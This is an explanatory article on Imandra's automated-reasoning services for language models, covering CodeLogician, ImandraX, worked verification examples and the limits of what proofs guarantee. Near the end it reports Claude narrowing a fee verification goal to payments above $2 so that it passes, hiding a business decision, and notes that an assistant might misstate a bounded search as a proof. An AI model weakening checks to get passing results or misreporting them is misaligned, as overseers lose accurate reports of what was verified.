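# Imandra's "reasoning as a service" for language models: how it works and what it guarantees

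## What Imandra offers to users of language models

Imandra is a company that sells automated reasoning software, which uses fixed rules of logic to work out whether a statement about another program is true. Grant Passmore and Denis Ignatovich founded it in 2014 to check the trading systems of banks and stock exchanges. Since 2023 it has also aimed its reasoning engine at people who use large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The language model translates a problem into logic, and Imandra's engine proves or refutes statements about the problem.

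A large language model (LLM) is trained to predict text. It can write prose and code, and translate between languages, including programming languages. It can also hallucinate, which means presenting a false or invented statement as fact. A hallucination reads just like a true statement, so the reader has to check it by some other means. This matters more when a bank must show a regulator why its system ranked one customer's order above another's than when someone wants a recipe.

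Formal verification means proving mathematically that a formal model, which is a version of a program written in logical notation, has a stated property for every allowed input. Testing a fee calculator on ten thousand orders checks only those orders, while a proof that the fee is never negative covers every order the formal model allows. The drawback is the labour of writing the formal model and stating the property exactly. In *Imandra CodeLogician*, a paper by Imandra's own staff, Lin, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) say the need for specialists to do this has kept such methods out of everyday software work.

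A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network, here a language model, with a program that reasons by explicit logical rules. Ignatovich argued for this combination in the April 2024 press release that launched Imandra's first such assistant (Imandra, 2024). He said that LLMs are "good at translation and bad at reasoning", while automated reasoning is "bad at translation", because it requires the user to be very precise, "but incredible at reasoning". Language models now reason far better than they did in early 2024, but their answers still come without a guarantee unless something else checks them, which is the service Imandra sells.

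### A company from finance

Passmore earned his doctorate at Edinburgh in 2011 and stayed as a researcher until 2014, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Grant Passmore, Informatics alumnus and AI innovator, goes from strength to strength* (2019). He worked on methods for computers to prove or disprove statements in nonlinear arithmetic, where variables can be multiplied together. Ignatovich, a college friend, ran a trading desk at Deutsche Bank in London. Passmore, recounting the company's founding in PYMNTS's *Startup Brings Mathematical Precision to Amazon’s Gen AI*, said Ignatovich constantly worried that a developer might leave out one line of code and make the trading system violate a regulation. "Finance needs it. Financial regulators need it, and finance can pay for it," Passmore said of the technique.

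Tools for checking programs already existed, but according to *Financial Compliance with Automated Reasoning*, a case study on the website of the programming language OCaml, they worked only on problems of a fixed size. Trading systems contain recursive functions, which call themselves and so can process a list of any length. Imandra built its engine to handle these functions. The early entries in Imandra's media list range from a 2015 case study of an American regulator's fine against a UBS trading venue to a 2016 formal model of the machine that runs Ethereum contracts and 2018 posts about robots.

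Goldman Sachs is Imandra's best-known client. According to the abstract of a 2019 talk at ICFP, an academic conference on functional programming, the bank was publicly using Imandra to design and audit some of its most complex trading algorithms. Imandra has announced a more recent partnership with BLOX Markets, a New York company that is developing a share-trading venue for retail orders.

The company raised $5 million in seed money in 2019, and PYMNTS put its total funding at $23 million in an article that mentions events of August 2025. Citi led the latest round, and other investors include Green Visor Capital, Albion, IQ Capital and LiveOak Venture Partners.

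### The products, 2023 to 2026

Imandra's first offer to users of language models appears to have been a ChatGPT plugin in 2023, but the company's media list, which runs to April 2024, doesn't mention one. The closest entry is a video from 7 July 2023 titled "Imandra: automated reasoning for LLMs". Any such plugin could no longer be running, because OpenAI has discontinued ChatGPT plugins, according to a note later added to Wolfram's (2023) post about his own company's plugin, *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!*.

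FIX Wizard, which dates from 22 April 2024, is much better documented. FIX (Financial Information eXchange) is the protocol trading firms use to send one another electronic orders. Each firm may customise it, and typically describes its own version in a PDF of a hundred pages or so. Passmore told PYMNTS that connecting a new participant sometimes took more than six months, and that with Imandra's tools it could be done within three days. FIX Wizard is a chat assistant built on a formal model of one such interface, which Imandra calls a "digital twin". An engineer at a client firm can ask it what the interface accepts or give it a log of messages, in which it can diagnose several faults at once and suggest fixes. It also gives guidance on certification tests. Passmore told The TRADE's *Imandra launches new AI assistant for FIX Connectivity suite* that the logical specification confines the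 LLM to the requirements of that interface. The narrow subject helps because the formal model exists before anyone asks a question, so the language model only has to translate the question.

In 2025 Imandra released products that handle subjects it had not modelled beforehand. On 25 February it released ImandraX, the current version of its engine, to selected partners (Imandra, 2025). ImandraX proves properties, finds counterexamples (concrete inputs for which a statement is false) and divides a program's inputs into regions. The company reported that ImandraX divides inputs more than four times faster than before. The important addition for users of language models was a new Python interface for AI agents. In these programs, a language model works through a task in several steps and calls other software along the way.

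CodeLogician followed on 26 March. This agent uses language models to turn source code into a formal model, then passes the model to ImandraX. Imandra opened it to selected partners and a waiting list, with Python supported first and Java and COBOL planned (Imandra, 2025). Lin and colleagues still listed Python as the accepted input in February 2026.

On 4 June, Imandra (2025) opened Imandra Universe, an online platform for its own and other people's reasoning engines. Besides ImandraX, it offered Prover9, an open-source theorem prover, and Gamma, a tool from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics for checking the designs of systems such as those in cars and defence equipment. PYMNTS compared the platform to Hugging Face, the public repository of machine-learning models. Imandra's *Universe*, a later documentation page, describes it more plainly as the account through which a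 customer subscribes, pays and gets the keys that connect the tools.

The platform's main novelty was that AI assistants could call it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for outside tools. Imandra advertised a ten-second setup and said that ChatGPT, Claude and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, could use the platform "directly". But in July 2026, more than a year after the launch, Imandra's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* pointed to setup guides for programmers' tools such as Cursor, Claude Code, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot. It still described integrations with web applications like ChatGPT and Claude as "under development", so people using ChatGPT in a browser had no ready-made way to connect.

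Imandra's later releases are also aimed at programmers. A second generation of CodeLogician went through test versions in late 2025 and reached version 2.3.0 on 24 March 2026, according to Imandra's user forum. It runs from the command line and covers a whole project, whereas the earlier agent handled one program at a time. The earlier agent also translated programs into logic itself. The new version has a mode that Lin and colleagues call "Bring-Your-Own-Agent", in which the customer's own assistant writes the formal model, gets the engine's response and tries again. In this mode, the quality of the translation depends partly on which assistant the customer chooses.

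Imandra released SpecLogician on 11 June 2026. Its announcement, *SpecLogician is Live!*, presents the product as a way to combine requirements, code, tests and logs into one formal model, so that a reviewer can see how a change affects a program's behaviour as well as its text. The model is built from small scenarios of the form "given this situation, when this happens, then that follows" because, according to the software's package description, language models struggle to write or maintain one large, consistent formal model. A free companion, Ponens, turns an AI agent's working session into a record of what it did, what it verified and what it left uncertain, according to Imandra's *ponens*. Another product, Grounds, was in private preview in December 2026.

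On 29 November 2026, Imandra's front page, *AI reasoning where correctness matters most*, listed three monthly plans: Builder at $25 (with the first seven days free), Pro at $129 and Team at $799.

### A call from an assistant, step by step

Imandra gives the example of planning an event with many parts. Claude may overlook a constraint when planning on its own, but with Imandra Universe connected, it can send the constraints to a reasoning engine. The mechanics of a call are easier to see in a smaller problem, such as a user asking an assistant whether a function that adds one to a number always returns a result larger than its input.

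The assistant's software gives the language model a description of each tool it may use. The model can then answer directly or output a request to call ImandraX. O'Reilly's *ChatGPT, Now with Plugins* describes a 2023 example in which ChatGPT, with the Wolfram plugin switched on, sent calculus questions to Wolfram but added 123456789 and 98776543321 by itself and got the sum wrong. Models have improved since, but an answer that a model gives without calling ImandraX still carries no guarantee from ImandraX.

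If the model does make the call, it has to write the problem in IML (Imandra Modeling Language), a subset of OCaml that the engine can treat as mathematical logic. Imandra's *Python library* uses this same function as its example, and the problem takes two lines:

```
let f x = x + 1
verify(fun x -> f x > x)
```

The first line defines the function. The second is a request for the engine to prove that the result exceeds x for every x. ImandraX processes this text without further help from the language model and returns a result. If it rejects the text, for instance because a definition is missing, the model can correct the text and resend it.

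The result is a proof if the statement is true, as this one is, and a counterexample if it is false. *Source code formal reasoning copilot*, a 2025 Imandra product page, gives an example of a false statement about a Python function that returns 9 for inputs above 22 and 100 + x for all others. The statement is that the result is always greater than 0. ImandraX returns x = −100, for which the function gives 0. A tester who tried a few dozen ordinary values could easily miss this case.

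Finally, the language model rewords this output for the user and may suggest a fix for the code. The engine's guarantee covers only the engine's own work, not what the language model does before and after it.

### The wording of the claims

Imandra's claims about hallucinations have varied in strength. In its 2024 FIX Wizard release, the company made the modest claim that the design "alleviates LLM woes like hallucinations". A year later, the CodeLogician product page called mathematical reasoning "the only way to address the inherent flaws of LLMs", and listed hallucinations first among those flaws. That claim goes too far, because people also catch hallucinations by looking up sources or running tests, and a proof about a program doesn't help against an invented quotation. None of the company's releases from April 2024 to June 2025 promises output free of hallucinations. The Universe release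 comes closest, offering to let AI systems "verify outputs with mathematical rigor".

Imandra's claims about code have varied in strength. In *Agentic governance platform for AI coding*, from January 2026, Imandra promises proof that systems meet their specifications "with absolute certainty". On its front page in November 2026, it said only that CodeLogician is "striving to create" a formal model equivalent to the original code. The difference matters because a proof about the model applies to the code only if the two behave alike. Passmore also told PYMNTS that around 60% of AI-generated code contains bugs and that CodeLogician can make 96% of the code correct within three rounds. The article cites no study for either figure.

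Imandra aims its claims about record-keeping at banks and other supervised firms. In its 2024 release it offers "independently verifiable audit trails that meet stringent regulatory requirements", and on its ImandraX page it says the engine explains its steps with "independently auditable output". A proof suits this purpose because another person or program can check its steps, which nobody can do with a language model's bare assertion. But the release names no regulation that the trails satisfy and no regulator that has accepted them. In the same release Passmore said that LLMs "ultimately cannot be trusted in regulated environments" on their own. On its front page in November 2026, Imandra made a smaller claim, that CodeLogician uses techniques that highly regulated industries rely on. Goldman Sachs's use of the engine supports that claim, though it began years before Imandra attached a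 language model to the engine.

Imandra was still advertising record-keeping on 4 December 2026. Its home page listed the lack of a "logical audit trail or independently-verifiable claims" and the difficulty of using purely statistical AI in regulated industries among the problems of coding with such AI.

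## How CodeLogician turns code into logic and analyses it

CodeLogician turns a Python program into a formal model, which ImandraX then analyses. Lin and colleagues print one such program in full, a small simulation of stock exchange auctions. It is a useful example because ImandraX found a fault in it that a reader could easily miss.

For most of the day, an exchange matches buy and sell orders as they arrive. In an auction, it collects orders for a while (the auction call) and then matches them all at a single price (uncrossing). A trader can also send a good-till-time order, which expires at a time the trader chooses. The simulation tracks the clock, the state of the auction and one good-till-time order. It runs in ticks, each of which advances the clock by one.

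### From Python to a formal model

CodeLogician first collects information about the program. According to Imandra's documentation page *CodeLogician Agent*, this includes the types of the variables, the outside libraries and any complicated mathematical functions. CodeLogician needs the types because IML fixes each variable's type in advance, whereas a Python variable can hold nothing at first, then text, then a number. It uses ordinary program-analysis tools to infer types that the programmer left out. The auction program is easier than most because it already states its types.

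The next job is to rewrite the parts of the program that IML doesn't allow. A function in IML can't change anything outside itself. If a Python function updates a shared clock, the IML version has to take the old time as an input and return the new time as part of its result. The auction program already works this way, since each of its functions takes the whole state of the exchange and returns a new one. It does contain a loop, which goes through a list of messages and handles each in turn. IML has no loops, so CodeLogician replaces them with recursive functions. The recursive version would look something like this:

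```
let rec run state msgs =
  match msgs with
  | [] -> state
  | m :: rest -> run (step m (clear_events state)) rest
```

If no messages remain, the function returns the state as it stands. Otherwise it handles the first message and calls itself on the rest.

Once a language model has written the IML, CodeLogician submits it to ImandraX, which rejects it if a definition is missing or the types don't match. Before admitting the code, ImandraX also has to prove that every function finishes. A function defined as f(x) = f(x) + 1 never does, and if the engine accepted that definition as an equation, it could subtract f(x) from both sides, conclude that 0 = 1, and then prove anything. ImandraX proves that a recursive function finishes by finding a quantity that shrinks with every call, which in the example above is the number of messages left. It can often find this quantity itself, and otherwise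 the user can supply it.

When ImandraX rejects a model, CodeLogician passes the error messages back to the language model, which tries again. After three failed attempts, a limit users can change, the agent stops and asks a person for help. A model that ImandraX admits is usable as logic, but it can still behave differently from the Python program.

### Outside libraries

Most programs call libraries that CodeLogician doesn't translate. It represents such a call with an opaque function, which has a declared type but unspecified behaviour. Imandra's *Thinking Formally* gives the example of a program that gets a random number from a Python library and returns 1 if the number is above 0.4, 2 if it is from 0 to 0.4, and 3 if it is negative. ImandraX assumes only that the opaque function returns a real number. It can therefore prove that the program returns 1, 2 or 3, but it can't rule out 3,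 even though the library never produces a negative number.

The user can add this knowledge as an axiom, a statement that ImandraX accepts without proof. Given the axiom that the number lies between 0 and 1, ImandraX proves that the program never returns 3. Imandra then tries a stricter axiom, that the number lies between 0 and 0.3, and ImandraX proves that the program always returns 2. The real library often returns numbers above 0.3, so the second result is false for the real program. ImandraX can't compare an axiom with the library's code, so whoever writes the axiom has to make sure it is true. The assumptions are written down, so a reviewer can see which ones a proof depends on.

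A model with an opaque function can't be run because part of it is undefined, so CodeLogician can't produce test cases from it. One remedy is to replace the opaque function with an approximation. For the sine function, Imandra uses a six-term formula that goes up to the eleventh power of the angle. For angles between −π and π, the error is less than 0.001, but at 10 radians the formula gives about −1,057, while the true sine is −0.54. Lin and colleagues describe such approximations as supporting rigorous reasoning "within known bounds", and here the user has to make sure the angles stay within them.

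CodeLogician records its progress on each file as one of four formalization levels:

- Unknown: CodeLogician has not yet tried to model the file.
- Error during validation: ImandraX rejected the model.
- Admitted with opaqueness: ImandraX accepted the model, but at least one function in it is opaque. ImandraX can prove statements about the model, subject to any axioms.
- Admitted transparent: the model has no opaque functions, so it can also be run and used to generate tests.

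The auction program does no work through outside libraries, so its model can reach the highest level.

### Verification goals

A verification goal is a true-or-false statement about the model that ImandraX tries to prove for all inputs. CodeLogician can draw goals from comments in the source code, and users can add their own. The comments in the auction program list nine goals, including that the exchange should reject a good-till-time order whose expiry time has passed. In another case study on the London Stock Exchange's fees, the goal was that an order that must trade immediately or be cancelled always costs exactly £0.01 more than an otherwise identical order that stays open for the day. ImandraX proved this for every combination of inputs to the model.

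ImandraX usually starts by looking for a counterexample, using a method called unrolling. It replaces calls to recursive functions with their definitions, one call at a time. After each replacement, a solver (a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together) looks for an input that makes the goal false using only the calls replaced so far. If the solver finds one, the goal is refuted. If it shows that no such input exists however many more calls are replaced, the goal is proved. Otherwise, ImandraX stops at a limit, 100 steps by default, and reports only that it found no counterexample up to that depth.

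Imandra's *Unrolling* illustrates the limit with a function that counts down from x to 0 and then returns 1. ImandraX proved that the result is 1 for every x below 99. The result is also 1 for every x below 100, but ImandraX failed to prove this because the countdown from 99 takes more steps than the default limit allows.

Proof by induction has no such limit. In the countdown, if x is 0 or less, the function returns 1 immediately. If x is greater than 0, the function returns whatever it returns for x − 1, so if the answer is 1 for x − 1, it is also 1 for x. Together, these two facts prove that the answer is 1 for every whole number. Imandra's *Induction* explains that ImandraX works out the structure of such a proof from the way the function calls itself. The shrinking quantity used to prove that the function finishes also justifies the induction. A difficult goal may allow several inductions,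 and if ImandraX picks an unhelpful one, the user can tell it which function to base the induction on.

Passmore, Cruanes and colleagues (2020) wrote in *The Imandra Automated Reasoning System (system description)* that, with an earlier version of the engine, they "almost always" tried unrolling before induction, because the first versions of a model and its goals usually contain mistakes and trying to prove a false statement wastes effort. A counterexample is more useful at that stage, because the user can run it through the model and see where things go wrong.

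### The good-till-time order, tick by tick

The auction program has to follow a rule in the London Stock Exchange's *MIT201 Guide to the Trading System*. Under this rule, a good-till-time order due to expire during an auction call stays in force until the uncrossing is complete, so it can take part in the auction. The program does this by moving the order's expiry to at least one tick after the scheduled uncrossing.

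A second feature also changes the timing. If market orders, which are orders to trade without a stated price, are still waiting when the uncrossing is due, the program delays it by a set extension period.

The goal was that an uncrossing and an expiry never happen in the same tick, from any valid starting state and for any sequence of messages. ImandraX refuted it with a counterexample that needs only two ticks. At time 2699, an auction call is in progress, market orders are waiting, and the extension period is 1. The uncrossing and the expiry of the good-till-time order are both due at 2700.

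On the first tick, the clock moves to 2700. The program checks the order and, because an auction is in progress, moves the order's expiry to 2701. It then checks the auction. The uncrossing is due, but market orders are waiting, so the program delays the uncrossing by 1, also to 2701.

On the second tick, the clock moves to 2701. The program checks the order first and expires it. It then checks the auction, finds that the extension is over and carries out the uncrossing. Both events happen in the same tick, and the order expires just before the auction it had a right to join.

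Each feature works by itself, but the expiry depends on the scheduled time of the uncrossing, which the other feature can change. A tester would have to combine an auction, waiting market orders and a particular expiry time to find the fault. The goal is also narrower than the exchange's rule. With an extension of 2, the order would expire a whole tick before the uncrossing, which would break the rule but not the goal.

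The fault ImandraX found is in Imandra's program, not in the live exchange. Lin and colleagues describe the program as a version of the exchange's rules "extended (by Imandra)". According to its guide, the real exchange also has extensions for market orders, but expiry waits until the uncrossing has finished. In Imandra's program, expiry comes one tick after the scheduled time.

### Dividing the inputs into regions

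A verification goal answers one question about a program. Region decomposition is for users who want to see everything a function can do. It divides the function's inputs into finitely many groups, each with one description of the function's behaviour. Lin and colleagues illustrate it with a function that calculates a discount from the type of customer and the amount of the order. The function treats amounts above 100 differently, and amounts are whole numbers, so ImandraX finds four regions:

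| Customer | Amount of order | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 or less | 0 |
| Standard | 101 or more | 10 |
| Premium | 100 or less | 10 |
| Premium | 101 or more | 20 |

Every possible order belongs to exactly one region. The two middle regions have the same discount, but ImandraX lists them separately because their conditions differ. The user can ask it to merge regions that have the same result.

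ImandraX also gives a sample input for each region, and another Imandra tool turns the samples into Python tests. For standard customers, one test checks that an order of 0 gets no discount, and the other checks that an order of 101 gets a discount of 10. These tests cover both regions, but both would still pass if a programmer made the common mistake of writing "100 or more" instead of "more than 100", because only an order of exactly 100 would get the wrong discount. The list of regions shows the exact boundary, so a careful reader could add a test for an order of 100.

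Larger functions have more regions. Imandra found 44 in the rules that the Swiss exchange SIX uses to price trades. The London fee calculation has only six, but they show that small trades are charged at a higher rate. The standard fee is 0.45 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the trade's value, with a minimum of 11p, so the minimum applies to any trade below £2,444.44. On a £1,000 trade, it comes to 1.1 basis points, or about 2.4 times the standard rate. Lin and colleagues give these last two figures as 11 and 24, which are ten times too high.

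When there are too many regions to read, users can narrow the analysis in two ways. One is to add a side condition, which limits the analysis to inputs that meet some requirement. In the discount example, if the side condition required a premium customer, ImandraX would list only the last two regions, and the result would not cover standard customers.

The user can also name basis functions, which ImandraX treats as single units without analysing their contents. Imandra gives the example of a function that decides whether one transaction is more important than another. The first transaction is more important if it has more than twice the value of the second. Otherwise, the function compares their dates. This means comparing the year, month, day, hour, minute and second in turn, which can end in 13 ways, so the whole function has 14 regions. With the date comparison as a basis function, it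 has two regions, one where the first transaction has more than twice the value and one where the function returns the result of the date comparison.

### Coding agents and whole projects

When a customer's own coding agent writes the formal model, it works from the command line, according to Imandra's package page for CodeLogician. The agent uses one command to get instructions for IML, another to submit its model, and a third to learn how to correct any errors.

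Imandra's *Using Claude & CodeLogician to formally verify a Stripe Payment Flow* reports an experiment in which Claude did all this for a program that takes payments through Stripe. Claude translated the Python, wrote the goals and revised its work when ImandraX found counterexamples. The process exposed a real bug in a function Claude had written to collect payments. Region decomposition found 84 cases, while Imandra estimates that Claude would have written about 10 tests on its own. However, some of the goals Claude wrote were logically wrong.

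When CodeLogician works through a whole project, it starts with files that don't depend on any others. In an example from Lin and colleagues, `helpers.py` uses functions from `math_ops.py` and `basic.py`, and `math_ops.py` uses functions from `basic.py`. CodeLogician models `basic.py` first, then `math_ops.py` using the first model, and finally `helpers.py` using both. If it worked in the opposite order, it would have to treat the missing functions as opaque, and ImandraX could prove less about them.

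CodeLogician can also run continuously and watch the project for changes. If a programmer edits `math_ops.py`, it updates the models of that file and of `helpers.py`, but not of `basic.py`. If an edit makes the code unreadable, it keeps the last working models until the programmer fixes the problem.

### Which code is suitable

CodeLogician is meant for application software, especially business logic such as fees, order handling and approval rules. Code that works close to the hardware is out of scope. Imandra gives the example of a C program that sorts a list. ImandraX needs only a model of the sorting method to prove that the list comes out in order, but to prove that the program never uses memory it has already released, it would also need a model of how the computer manages memory, which CodeLogician doesn't supply. Imandra's engineers built the equivalent model for Ethereum contracts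 themselves.

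## What a proof covers and where errors can remain

When ImandraX proves a verification goal, it establishes that the goal holds for every input the formal model allows, given the axioms the proof uses. In the London Stock Exchange fee example, it proves that the model's fee function charges exactly £0.01 more for an order that must trade immediately or be cancelled. The proof would still be valid if the Python program charged £0.02 more for such an order, or if the program's author had misread the exchange's price list.

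A firm that relies on the result therefore also needs the formal model to match the code, the axioms to be true and the goal to express what the firm wants. It has to trust the engine and the language model's summary too. Imandra responds to most of these problems, usually by letting people review the assumptions, the goal or the formal model's behaviour.

This works fairly well for axioms, which Lin and colleagues call "explicit and local". But a reviewer who checks axioms one at a time can miss a contradiction between them. Suppose one axiom puts a library's random number at 0.3 or less and another puts it above 0.5. No number satisfies both, so ImandraX can use the two axioms to prove any goal, true or false. Inconsistent axioms prove too much "no matter how elegant the software is", according to *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a 2026 university course text on proof software.

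### Does the model match the code?

A netting engine that Lin and colleagues analysed shows how hard it can be to tell. When many firms owe one another money, a clearing house can add up what each firm owes and is owed, so that each makes or receives a single payment. In the paper's example, A owes B 100, B owes C 50 and C owes A 30. After netting, A pays 70, B receives 50 and C receives 20.

The engine has to meet two requirements. The net positions must add up to zero, because netting doesn't create or destroy money. Netting also must not increase anyone's exposure, which is the amount they stand to pay or receive. Lin and colleagues report that CodeLogician found a violation of each requirement before any testing and proved the code correct after repairs.

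The counterexample to the exposure requirement is a trade of −10,834 in which the payer and receiver have the same empty name. Lin and colleagues say the program accepted negative amounts, and that this trade gives a net exposure of 21,668 and a gross exposure of 10,834.

The Python listing in the paper's appendix behaves differently. It checks each trade on creation and raises an error if the amount is negative or if the payer and receiver are the same. The trade fails both checks, so it would never reach the netting function.

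Even if it did, the net exposure would be 0, not 21,668. The netting function subtracts the amount from the payer's position and adds it to the receiver's. Here the payer and receiver are the same participant, so subtracting −10,834 from zero gives 10,834, and adding −10,834 brings the position back to zero. A net exposure of 21,668 would require two participants, one at 10,834 and the other at −10,834. The listing's exposure check would still fail, but only because it adds up the trade amounts with their minus signs, giving a gross exposure of −10,834, which is less than 0.

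Lin and colleagues don't print the formal model, so there are at least two possible explanations. The language model may have left the checks out of the translation, in which case ImandraX found a fault that the Python program didn't have. The authors may instead have added the checks after finding the fault and then printed the later version. Either way, a second check inside the netting function would be sensible, because Python lets other code change a trade's amount after the trade is created.

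The exposure requirement has a bigger problem, because a single ordinary trade violates it. The listing adds up the participants' net positions, ignoring minus signs, and requires the total to be no more than the sum of the trade amounts. If A pays B 100 and there are no other trades, A's position is −100 and B's is 100, so the net total is 200 while the trade amounts sum to 100.

Yet Lin and colleagues report that ImandraX proved this requirement for the repaired program. If the engine is sound, it must have proved something other than the printed version. It may have proved the version in the paper's prose, under which no individual party's exposure may increase. That version is true of the netting function as long as trade amounts can't be negative. But a reader of the paper can't tell which statement ImandraX proved.

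Imandra addresses the translation problem with region decomposition. Lin and colleagues count a model as correct if it gives the same outputs as the source code for the same inputs "within the modeled domain", and they suggest using the list of regions to spot mismatches. Someone who saw a region for negative trades and knew that the Python program rejects them could catch a faulty translation of the netting engine. But ImandraX analyses only the IML, so the comparison with the Python depends on that person's knowledge and patience.

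### Exact numbers and rounded ones

The netting engine's other reported bug comes from floating-point numbers, which Python normally uses. They have a limited number of binary digits, so they can't represent 0.1 exactly. If A pays 0.1 to B and 0.2 to C, the listing gives A a position of −0.30000000000000004. The three positions then add up to about −0.00000000000000003, which breaks the rule that they must add up to exactly zero.

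IML's real numbers have no such rounding. Imandra defines a real number as an exact fraction in its reference for the previous engine, and gives floating-point numbers a separate type. Imandra says in its guide to the differences between the two engines that they "share a foundational logic", and lists no switch to rounded numbers.

With exact numbers, the netting engine has no zero-sum bug, because every trade takes an amount from one position and adds the same amount to another. ImandraX could have found the rounding error only if the formal model represented floating-point arithmetic explicitly. Otherwise, the language model probably noticed the error by reading the Python, which would still be useful but would not carry ImandraX's guarantee.

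Lin and colleagues fixed the bug by switching to Python's Decimal type, which stores 0.1 exactly. Decimal rounds results to 28 significant digits by default, which is more than enough for ordinary sums of money, so the exact model closely matches the repaired program in this respect.

In the fee example, the proof matches the claim made about it less closely. Some liquidity providers, firms that get special rates for regularly offering to trade, pay a rate of zero with no minimum charge. ImandraX proved that their execution fee is exactly zero for a trade of any value. Lin and colleagues say this ensures that such firms "are never accidentally charged due to floating-point errors". But the proof goal they print represents the trade's value as a real number, so the proof can't rule out floating-point errors.

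The conclusion is probably true anyway, because any finite floating-point number multiplied by zero is exactly zero, but the proof doesn't use that fact. At other rates, rounding could matter, for example when a fee falls very close to half a penny.

Other tools have this problem too. Vehicle is a language for stating requirements for neural networks, and it can pass them to Imandra and other provers. Its documentation warns that the gap between real and floating-point numbers can lead to soundness bugs, which let a tool accept a false statement as proved.

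### Is it the right goal?

A proof is useful only if the formal goal matches what the user meant to check. One of Imandra's beginner examples has a comment asking CodeLogician to verify that a function "always returns a positive value". The function squares negative numbers and returns all others unchanged, so for 0 it returns 0. ImandraX will refute the goal if the language model formalizes "positive" as more than zero, but can prove it if the model formalizes the word as zero or more. The user has to read the formal goal to know which property ImandraX checked.

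The experiment with Stripe payments, in which Claude wrote both the model and the goals for a web application of about 700 lines, produced a more serious example. *Managing Complexity with Math and Logic* (Ignatovich, 2026) reports that ImandraX accepted Claude's model, and that Ignatovich and Claude were both confident in it.

One goal was that refunds never exceed the amount captured (collected from the customer), and that the amount captured never exceeds the order amount. ImandraX found an order for 8,957 that had been captured in full, with 1,238 refunded. If the program then captured 1 from that order, it replaced the captured total with 1 but left the refund total at 1,238. Claude fixed this by resetting the refund total to zero at each capture.

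The repaired function meets the goal but erases the record of the earlier refund. Depending on its accounting rules, a business might prefer to forbid a second capture instead. Both designs would satisfy the goal about amounts, so that goal can't be used to choose between them.

Claude also wrote a goal that was wrong. The intended rule was that an order without approval can't be captured, but Claude wrote that after any attempt to capture such an order, its status is not "captured". ImandraX refuted this with an order that was already captured, which the function had correctly left unchanged. Claude added the condition that the order must not already be captured. After the repairs and two added features, ImandraX proved all 14 goals, seven of them about amounts.

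Imandra mainly uses counterexamples to deal with bad goals, which works well when a bad goal is false but can't help when it is true. For example, in the Stripe model, any order with both the status "captured" and the status "cancelled" has a refund total of zero. This is true because an order has only one status at a time, so no such order exists. ImandraX could prove this goal, but users would learn nothing about refunds from the proof.

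Narrowing a goal can also make it true. In February 2026, Ignatovich described another experiment, in which Claude invented a payment gateway and used CodeLogician to look for edge cases. One goal was that a fee never exceeds the amount of the payment. The fee for a bank transfer was $1.50 plus 0.8% of the amount, and ImandraX produced a counterexample of about $1.51. The fee takes the whole payment at that amount, and the merchant loses money on anything smaller.

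Ignatovich saw two options: changing the fee policy or documenting where the rule holds. Claude limited the goal to payments above $2, reran the analysis and got a proof. The fee stayed the same, so a merchant who accepts a $1 transfer still pays about $1.51 for it.

The narrower goal is true, and anyone who reads it can see the $2 limit. But the agent trying to get a passing result was also free to change the goal. Whether to set a minimum payment is a business decision for a payments company, and a manager who saw only that the fee goal had passed would not know there was a decision to make.

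### What the generated tests add

Running the tests that Imandra's tools generate from regions is another way to compare the model with the code. If the original program's outputs match the model's predictions, that is some evidence that the two agree.

In the Stripe model, 53 of the 84 regions were in the function that captures payments. Claude adapted the resulting tests to the Python program, which passed all 84. These tests show only that the program and the model agree on 84 inputs, though Ignatovich concludes that the program "matches the verified IML model across every execution path".

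The discount function's two tests for standard customers, with orders of 0 and 101, can miss a wrong threshold. If a programmer sets the threshold at 50 instead of 100, the program still passes both tests, but an order of 75 wrongly gets a discount of 10.

A formal model behaves the same way throughout each of its regions, but the tests are meant to check whether the code does too. If the Python program had a special rule for orders of exactly 500 and the language model left it out of the translation, the formal model would have no region for that rule, so the tests would probably not include an order of 500.

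Some of the samples also describe situations that should never occur. The one Stripe test that Ignatovich prints in full starts with an order with 1 captured and 3 refunded, which already violates the goal about amounts. Region decomposition includes impossible orders unless a side condition rules them out.

Generated tests are better than a handful written by a programmer or a language model, because they cover every kind of behaviour in the formal model. Users could also run the formal model and the code on thousands of random inputs and compare the results. This would catch many more translation errors, but it would not prove that the two are equivalent.

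### Can anyone check the proof?

Imandra criticises AI coding based on statistics alone for offering no "independently-verifiable claims", which implies that others can independently verify Imandra's results. Independent checking matters for proofs because a verification engine is a large program and can contain errors.

The usual way to support such a claim is to meet the De Bruijn criterion, which requires every proof to be checkable by a small program that people can inspect independently. The engine that searches for proofs can then be very complicated, because the checker should reject any incorrect proof it produces. The checker could contain an error too, but a small program is much easier to examine.

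In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, including Passmore, point out that programs for verifying neural networks are complex and prone to errors. They have the verifier produce a proof that a separate program can check, and they wrote such a checker in Imandra. The same argument applies equally to ImandraX.

Imandra's documentation doesn't show that ImandraX works this way. In an example from Imandra's guide to the programming interface, the engine proves that reversing a list twice restores the original, and returns the word "proved" and a printed version of the proof. But when the engine finds an example or a counterexample, the response includes data that other software can decode and use. The guide doesn't mention a separate program for checking proofs.

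In the code editor VS Code, users can read a report that lists the steps of a proof. In *First steps with ImandraX* (2025), Imandra's Samer Abdallah uses one such report to find which earlier result the engine used at a particular step. But he describes the proofs as long sequences of steps, often with several inductions, and few bank auditors could check one by hand.

An auditor could also rerun the proof, which requires a key from Imandra Universe, according to the instructions in Imandra's public code repository. A second run would show whether someone had altered the model or invented the result, but it would not expose an error in ImandraX, because the same engine would probably repeat it.

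A statement can pass in ImandraX even if an earlier statement it depends on fails. ImandraX saves time by working on all the statements in a file at once, and while proving each one it assumes that the earlier ones are true. An auditor therefore has to confirm that everything a proof relies on has also passed.

Counterexamples are much easier to check independently than proofs. Anyone with the code can run it on the input and see what happens, without trusting or understanding ImandraX. For example, a reader can find that the netting engine's listing rejects the trade of −10,834 by running it. The documented ways of checking a proof still require the user to trust ImandraX.

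### The answer the user sees

Most users of an AI assistant see only the language model's account of the engine's output, and that account can be wrong. In the payment example, the engine found that fees never exceed payments above $2. A summary that left out "above $2" would be false. An assistant might also report that ImandraX proved a goal when the engine had only failed to find a counterexample within its default limit of 100 steps.

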